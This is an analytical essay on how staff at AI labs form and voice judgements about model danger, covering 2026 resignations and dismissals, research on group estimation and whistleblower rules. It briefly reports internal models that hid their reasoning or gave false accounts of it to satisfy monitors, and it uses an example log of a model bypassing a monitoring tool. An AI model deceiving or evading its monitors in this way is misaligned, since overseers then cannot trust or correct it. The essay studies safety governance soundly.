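Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. An estimate of 10 percent was therefore not unusual four years earlier. But the survey covered different people, and nobody has published monthly estimates from Hubinger or his colleagues for 2026, so we can't tell from these figures whether their estimates changed.

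Both accounts are probably right, but about different beliefs. Many of these staff had thought for years that AI might one day be catastrophic, and in September they said so more openly. Over the summer, they seem to have changed their minds about how soon trouble would come and how far they could trust their companies to contain it. An evaluator could keep her estimate of the long-run chance of catastrophe at 10 percent while losing confidence that anyone could control this year's models.

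Two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had started as a small informal project. It aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Organising can deal with the weak point in Granovetter's example, since an organiser can ask ten people privately whether they would speak if the others did, so nobody has to go first. Without a membership figure, the coalition is evidence only that some people were willing to organise.

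Company leaders also made it easier for staff to speak. In the same week, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Once the chief executive has said that progress is too fast, an employee who agrees is no longer dissenting, so outsiders learn less from her agreement about what she would say against his wishes.

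### Resignation and dismissal at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and its current *Preparedness Framework*, resigned in the autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that safety work at the company began from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose. He thought AI developers should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe in his three and a half years there.

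Robinson called his resignation a cliché and said he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". Their example may have made leaving easier, but he also gave his own reason, which was that AI systems had become far more capable and dangerous than they were six months earlier. Mowshowitz, who described the resignations as a "preference cascade", noted that Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction. Counting resignations as support for a single belief would therefore obscure the fact that Robinson and Coxon feared different things.

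OpenAI staff disagreed with one another in their public replies. Joshua Achiam thought the core of the criticism was correct, and that practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. An employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models in steps and learning from their use, as "a massive success". He argued that if more powerful models turned out to be too dangerous, people would have found out through this policy. The company said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to.

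Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that they had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that critical debates about safety took place every day.

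The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

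Colleagues can become more careful without knowing who is right. An engineer who thinks there is even a one-in-five chance that the three lost their jobs for raising concerns has a reason to expect a larger penalty for speaking. If such a fear raised everybody's threshold by one in the original team of ten, nobody would speak. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid. Their claim is not strong evidence of what happened inside OpenAI, because they no longer worked there and were in a dispute with the company, but such fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

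Voluntary departures can also quieten a company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company had about 16 people working on the safety of very advanced AI, down from about 30. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Those who leave over safety are often the most willing to object. Suppose the person with a threshold of 0 resigns from the original team. The other nine will all speak if they still count her as one voice, but none will if they soon forget about her.

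### Unreleased models and unnamed sources

The worry became more specific in November. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the newest internal models. The sources described models that hid their reasoning, or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

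This event looks the most like a change of belief about particular models of any that year, because the sources tied their concern to recent test results. Staff at both companies may have reached similar conclusions from similar results, without influencing one another much. Some of them thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson cited a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to allow more security work.

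Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many employees are on each side. Suppose the two companies together employ 8,000 people and 5 percent are alarmed. A reporter would need to reach only 6 percent of those 400 people to find two dozen alarmed sources, and she could write much the same article if half the staff were alarmed. People choose whether to talk to a journalist, and one source often suggests another who shares her views. A calm employee has little reason to risk her job to tell a reporter that things are fine. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the two companies.

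Repeated coverage can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The Irish Times article and the one by Isaac and Conger are versions of the same New York Times story, and the nine people who described the July meetings appear to be among the dozen employees that story cites. The IBTimes UK article relays Mills's reporting, so the four articles draw on two sets of interviews.

### A former employee who changed his mind outside

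The most direct account of talk changing a belief is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which came at the end of the year. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team and quit about three months before writing the letter. He says that he then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other developers, people in AI safety and journalists, and that he was surprised by how much his perspective shifted.

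Zarkesh became less sure that Anthropic had made the world better, but also less suspicious of OpenAI. He does not claim to think the models are more dangerous now. He argues that Anthropic justifies pushing AI forward partly by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead, so its staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of their rivals. He found his own biases hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared them. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese article on the letter, adds that he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there.

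This is what one would expect if discussion inside a company cannot remove an error that everybody shares. But Zarkesh had doubts before he left, and he says the conversations strengthened some of them. He presumably could also partly choose whom he talked to. A person who moves from one group of like-minded people to another may be correcting a bias or acquiring a new one, and would probably find it hard to tell which.

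He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. In early December, Amodei announced several measures to slow development of the company's next generation of models, as IT之家 also reported.

### Staff who think the risks are manageable

Less is known about employees who are not alarmed, although there seem to be plenty of them. Mowshowitz, himself very worried, complained that much of Anthropic expects to muddle through because the company is better run than its competitors, and regards the remaining problems as ordinary engineering. Coxon criticised the industry as too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and thought people could use that paranoia to justify pressing ahead. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models tend to follow users' intentions better, though the consequences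 can be worse when they do not.

Staff who are less worried may also have reasons to keep quiet. In a group chat where everyone else is praising Coxon, an engineer who thinks he exaggerated may say nothing, and the worried members may overestimate how many people agree with them. A cascade can lead people to hide their confidence as well as their fear, and OpenAI's staff had already been through one that went against the people urging caution.

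### The 2023 letter for Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 percent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. The number of signatures reported in the press rose from about 500 to more than 700, out of roughly 770 employees, within a day or so. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in removing Altman, also signed.

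The fast rise in signatures after the letter became public looks more like a cascade than the July 2026 counts do. Many employees were no doubt sincere. They liked Altman, thought the board had explained itself badly and feared that the company would collapse. They also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares.

But Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressured to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, so she is not a neutral source.

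Once nearly everybody has signed an open letter, the penalty for speaking out in Kuran's model becomes a penalty for staying silent. When only about 40 names are missing, colleagues can work out whose they are. According to Transformer, those who appear not to have signed include Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, all of whom were known for their concern about AI safety and had left OpenAI by the following May. Leike had called on the board to resign, so not signing did not necessarily mean supporting the board.

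The letter was about who should lead the company, not whether a model was dangerous, so it does not show what staff thought of the risks. It also shows that signatures may reveal little about private judgement, even when almost everyone signs. The investigators whose work later cleared the way for Altman to rejoin the board could have asked employees what they really thought, but they gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer.

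## Procedures that change what discussion does

A developer can influence how its staff judge a model together by deciding when people write down their estimates, who speaks first, and what happens to an objection that fails to persuade the meeting. It cannot stop them from talking about the model, and has no good reason to try. Rules against retaliation protect a person who reports a concern, but a team that follows them can still talk its one worried member out of a correct estimate.

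### Private estimates before the meeting

The easiest procedure is to have everyone write down an estimate, and the reason for it, before hearing anyone else's. This gives the group independent first opinions and records any worries that people later stop mentioning. It may also make people harder to pressure, since Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much less after writing down their own answers. But people may feel just as committed to a wrong estimate. A second private estimate after the discussion lets them change their minds without announcing it. The form used to collect estimates also has to let people give very low percentages, as METR advised Anthropic.

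David Gustafson and colleagues (1973) compared several ways for groups to estimate likelihoods. In the most accurate groups, members estimated alone, talked, and then estimated alone again. Groups that exchanged written estimates without talking did worst. It was one laboratory experiment on problems with known answers, but it suggests that a company should have staff make their judgements privately both before and after discussion.

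Reviewers should probably discuss the facts before they see each other's estimates. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned at the start what the others preferred paid less attention to the information that followed and were less likely to solve a hidden profile. A facilitator who opens a review by showing everyone's numbers could therefore lose some of the benefit of collecting them privately.

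### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, used in the 2026 study of AI risks, in the 1950s. It replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires and gives participants feedback between rounds, so they see a senior person's estimate without knowing whose it is.

Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, and they criticised many of the studies for using students and general-knowledge questions.

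The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the estimates anonymous but lets people talk. To estimate a probability, each expert first researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible figures and a best guess. The group then sees the estimates without names and discusses why they differ, while a facilitator makes sure people address the evidence on both sides. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines these, usually by averaging.

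Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. The study didn't include groups that simply held a meeting, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the protocol. Hannah Fraser and colleagues reported in *Predicting Reliability through Structured Expert Elicitation with the repliCATS Process* (2023) that participants using a version of IDEA correctly classified 84 percent of research findings in a validation study as likely or unlikely to replicate.

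These questions resemble some safety judgements more than questions about lines on a card do, because experts had to weigh incomplete technical evidence. But their answers eventually became known, whereas a company that holds a model back may never find out whether it would have caused harm. It would therefore be better to test IDEA on questions that can be settled, such as whether an outside tester will break the safeguards within a month.

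### Leaders who speak last

Asking the most senior person to speak last removes one cue that staff might follow. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers trained some leaders to hold back their opinions and encourage discussion, and others to state their preferred solution early. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Timing alone may not explain this result, because the open leaders also encouraged discussion, and proposing more solutions doesn't mean a team chose the right one.

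Speaking order probably matters less when people have already written down a view, as the ICML reviewers had. Speaking last also does little to hide a leader's opinion if she has already revealed it, for example by telling everyone all week that the launch is on Thursday.

### How long to talk, and whom to hear

Harten, Meyer and Bellora-Bienengräber used a computer simulation to compare ways of running a risk workshop in *Talking about the likelihood of risks* (2022). An advantage of a simulation is that the researchers know the right answer. Nine simulated participants assessed a single risk that depended on 27 pieces of information, and each participant initially knew only some of them. In every round, one participant shared something and the others partly updated their beliefs. The discussion ended once the group's average had stayed within 2 percent for one, five or ten consecutive rounds,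 and the leader then adopted the majority's view.

| How the simulated workshop ran | High-likelihood risks judged correctly | Low-likelihood risks judged correctly | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random speakers, one stable round | 1.3% | 99.9% | 2.1 |
| Random speakers, five stable rounds | 61.2% | 80.8% | 17.8 |
| Random speakers, ten stable rounds | 80.9% | 75.3% | 33.5 |
| Priority to concerned participants, ten stable rounds | 88.9% | 89.0% | 33.8 |
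| Priority to dissenters, ten stable rounds | 91.2% | 64.1% | 33.3 |
| Priority to senior participants, ten stable rounds | 76.0% | 74.1% | 32.2 |
| Priority to those close to the group's view, ten stable rounds | 70.9% | 82.7% | 31.3 |

Longer discussion made the groups better at recognising high-likelihood risks but worse at recognising low-likelihood ones. At the start, participants didn't know that some issues existed, and most of the facts they had were reassuring. They rated almost every risk low, so they were right about the low ones largely by luck. As discussion continued, they learned that issues existed before they learned the details, and this uncertainty raised their estimates. Some low risks then looked high until somebody supplied the missing facts.

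After ten stable rounds, leaders who required unanimous agreement were right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for leaders who followed the majority. The gap arose partly because Harten and colleagues counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer.

Giving priority to concerned participants produced the best overall result, at 88.9 percent. But speakers in that version were also more likely to share their most worrying information, so the gain may have come from what they said as well as from who spoke. The simulated participants also weren't defending a launch or afraid of a manager. The results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people learn, and nobody has checked these percentages in real workshops. The mechanism is still plausible for a safety team, because an evaluator can't ask about a test if she doesn't know that anyone ran it.

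### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. This changes the arguments people hear and makes criticism part of somebody's role. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups of business students who used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process.

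Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the view she was assigned to argue. Another of Nemeth's experiments suggested that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more support for their original position, perhaps because they feel they have now heard the other side. The experiments measured people's thinking and ideas, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes estimates of danger more accurate.

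Privately collecting estimates from staff before a discussion can reveal who sincerely disagrees, which a company can't order anyone to do. If nobody is worried, the company can reasonably assign a critic instead. The critic will be more useful if she has time to run her own test, since a new result is harder for colleagues to dismiss as part of her role.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) suggests that a single dissenter can weaken a majority's influence, although the advisers in its experiment were AI models. In the experiment, 348 crowdworkers made yes-or-no predictions before and after advice, and 87 of them saw panels of five advisers, each of which was right 70 percent of the time overall. When predicting whether defendants would reoffend, participants switched to a unanimous panel's answer 67 percent of the time, but to the majority's answer only 38 percent of the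 time when one adviser dissented. The figures were 65 and 42 percent for predictions about speed dating, and 88 and 74 percent for predictions about income, where the difference was not statistically significant.

Weaker conformity didn't reliably make people more accurate. When participants' first predictions about reoffending differed from the majority's, their final answers were right 67 percent of the time with a unanimous panel of models and 37 percent with one dissenter. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent, which arose wherever the models differed, so those cases may have been harder and the majority less reliable. A dissenter can free people to follow their own judgement, but that improves accuracy only if their judgement is better than the majority's.

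A written minority opinion records an objection that did not persuade the group. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff who disagree with a document they helped review can file a non-concurrence, and managers respond to it in writing. Courts and regulators have long used such opinions, but there is little experimental evidence on how they affect decisions. The case for them rests on examples such as the *Challenger* disaster. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. They would have learned this from an objection attached to the company's recommendation.

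### One launch review under two procedures

The five colleagues in the earlier example privately put the chance of serious harm at 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percent. Suppose their company holds back any model for which the group's median estimate is above 5 percent. Only the colleague at 20 percent has read a log in which the model seems to have bypassed a monitoring tool.

| Stage | Open discussion | Private ratings first |
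|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Everyone reads the test summary | Everyone reads the summary, then sends a coordinator an estimate and a reason |
| Opening | The launch manager says the risk looks like 2 percent | The coordinator presents the reasons without names, starting with the log |
| Discussion | Three people agree with the manager; the fifth mentions an odd log but adds that it is probably nothing | The group examines the log and asks what else could explain it |
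| Judgement | The manager asks for objections and hears none | Everyone sends a second private estimate, and the manager gives her view afterwards |
| Record | "Low risk, no objections" | Both sets of estimates, the reasons and any remaining objection |

The worried colleague plays down the log during the open discussion, so the group misses her concern, and the minutes contain no record of it. The result would have been the same if she had said nothing. If the group collects private ratings first, it learns about the log even if she never speaks.

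If the others accept the log as evidence that triples the odds of serious harm, their estimates rise from 2, 2, 3 and 5 percent to about 5.8, 5.8, 8.5 and 13.6. The worried evaluator's estimate stays at 20 because she had already taken the log into account. The median rises from 3 to 8.5 percent, and the company holds the model back. If a colleague instead shows that a faulty test produced the log, she might, with good reason, lower her estimate to 3 percent, and the release would go ahead.

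The group could also dismiss the log too quickly. The median would then stay at 3 percent, and the company would release the model despite using the better procedure. The record would still include her estimate and objection, but they could affect the decision only if the executive making it read more than the median.

### Company rules on raising concerns

Most public promises by developers concern what happens to people who speak up. An open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", partly influenced these promises. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, claiming that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). According to TechRepublic's summary, they asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous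 way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations, support a culture of open criticism, and end retaliation against whistleblowers. Only the demand for open criticism directly concerned how colleagues talk to one another.

OpenAI has since broadened its written rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) gave violations of laws, regulations or company policies as its example of an AI safety concern. The version dated 12 January 2026 covers any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm, including weak safeguards and risks from new capabilities. Evaluators who think a model is dangerous are now covered even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy also bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and lets staff use an anonymous reporting line.

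OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. A report of misconduct can lead to a formal investigation. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI doesn't regard this as a formal investigation. The process can give decision-makers information they lacked, but they may have already decided that the model is safe.

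The policy also includes a reminder that after a well-reasoned debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but a nervous engineer could take it as advice to drop the matter. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The later dispute over the three researchers it dismissed shows how much a company and its staff can disagree about which disclosures are allowed.

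*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of 12 companies, scored provisions for speaking up separately from ways to challenge management. Anthropic got 90 percent for speaking up, largely because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. It got 25 percent for challenge because it asked for internal feedback only at its discretion. OpenAI got 25 percent for speaking up and 50 percent for challenge, the latter because of its Safety Advisory Group. A company's written policies can therefore protect critics well without giving them a regular role in decisions.

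G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90 percent for speaking up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. Most of the others, apparently including Google DeepMind, scored 10 percent or less. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation, but the assessment looked at safety frameworks. It scored what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. In answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said its whistleblowing policy was not public, while OpenAI linked to its own. OpenAI's score predates its 2026 policy.

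Rules on recording disagreement are less detailed. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might invalidate that justification. The document could be thorough and still omit that two members of the group disagreed. The version of Anthropic's policy in the assessment came closer to requiring a record of disagreement, since the company promised to send internal feedback, along with its deployment decision, to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an additional oversight body. Google DeepMind's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

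Some of these arrangements were changing in 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* by August. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company also gave the Preparedness team's duties to other groups, though it says the team remains. In February, Anthropic released a new policy that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. A team may assess a danger correctly and find that the company is no longer bound to respond as it once promised.

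### European and Californian law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Under the code, signs of such a culture include open challenge of decisions about severe risks, enough independence for the staff who assess those risks, and anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns. They also include staff use of internal reporting channels, yearly reminders to staff of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

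Some of these measures, especially independence and open challenge, could affect how a group reaches its judgement. But they are examples of a good culture, and a company can satisfy them without collecting any private estimates of a model's danger. The anonymous surveys cover whether people feel able to object, but not what they would say about a model that is about to be released.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the information. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50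 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken the Act.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These legal protections are much stronger than a promise in a staff policy, which, as AIWI points out, usually creates no rights that an employee can enforce in court.

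SB 53 is less help to an engineer outside the risk team, or to an evaluator with a hunch about a strange log. Other Californian whistleblower laws may protect them, but only if they report a suspected breach of law or a workplace hazard. SB 53 also doesn't require managers to hear the evaluator's view before they decide whether to release a model. If the board learns of her concern in a quarterly summary, the model may already have been public for two months.

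AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people tell their employer first and would make up most of the cases even if the two were equally risky.

### What the procedures cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. In the simulation, going from one stable round to ten made the discussion 16 times as long. A full Delphi study can take months, as the one on AI risks did. Private estimates take only minutes, so a team could still use them when OpenAI's rules give it half an hour to show that an alert is false. More elaborate methods suit scheduled launch reviews, provided the company starts them before announcing a launch date.

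Procedures that catch more dangers can also cause more false alarms. Suppose a company reviews 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its panels are as accurate as the simulated ones. With random speakers and ten stable rounds, it would catch about 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly hold back 22 of the safe ones. With priority given to concerned participants, it would catch about 9 and wrongly hold back 10. If it stopped after one stable round, it would have almost no false alarms but miss all or nearly all of the dangerous models. A false alarm might lead to a few weeks of further testing, and staff who see too many may begin to ignore warnings.

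Written estimates and minority opinions may leak or come up in a lawsuit. Staff who know this may write more cautiously, and managers may restrict access so tightly that nobody with power reads the objections. An outside custodian could hold the individual ratings while the final decision-maker receives the reasons behind them, though the company would have to trust the custodian with confidential information.

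Anonymity can also hide expertise. In simulations by Harten and colleagues where information was spread evenly and participants ignored rank, groups judged 78.2 percent of risks correctly if they knew who the experts were and 73.8 percent if they didn't. Colleagues have good reason to give more weight to a warning about hacking from the person who ran the hacking tests. OpenAI's policy similarly describes resolving safety concerns as "a high context endeavor" best suited to ordinary discussion. OpenAI's anonymous line lets the compliance team ask follow-up questions. A coordinator in a launch review could attach each person's relevant experience to their reasons, but in a team of five, mentioning that someone ran the hacking tests would identify them.
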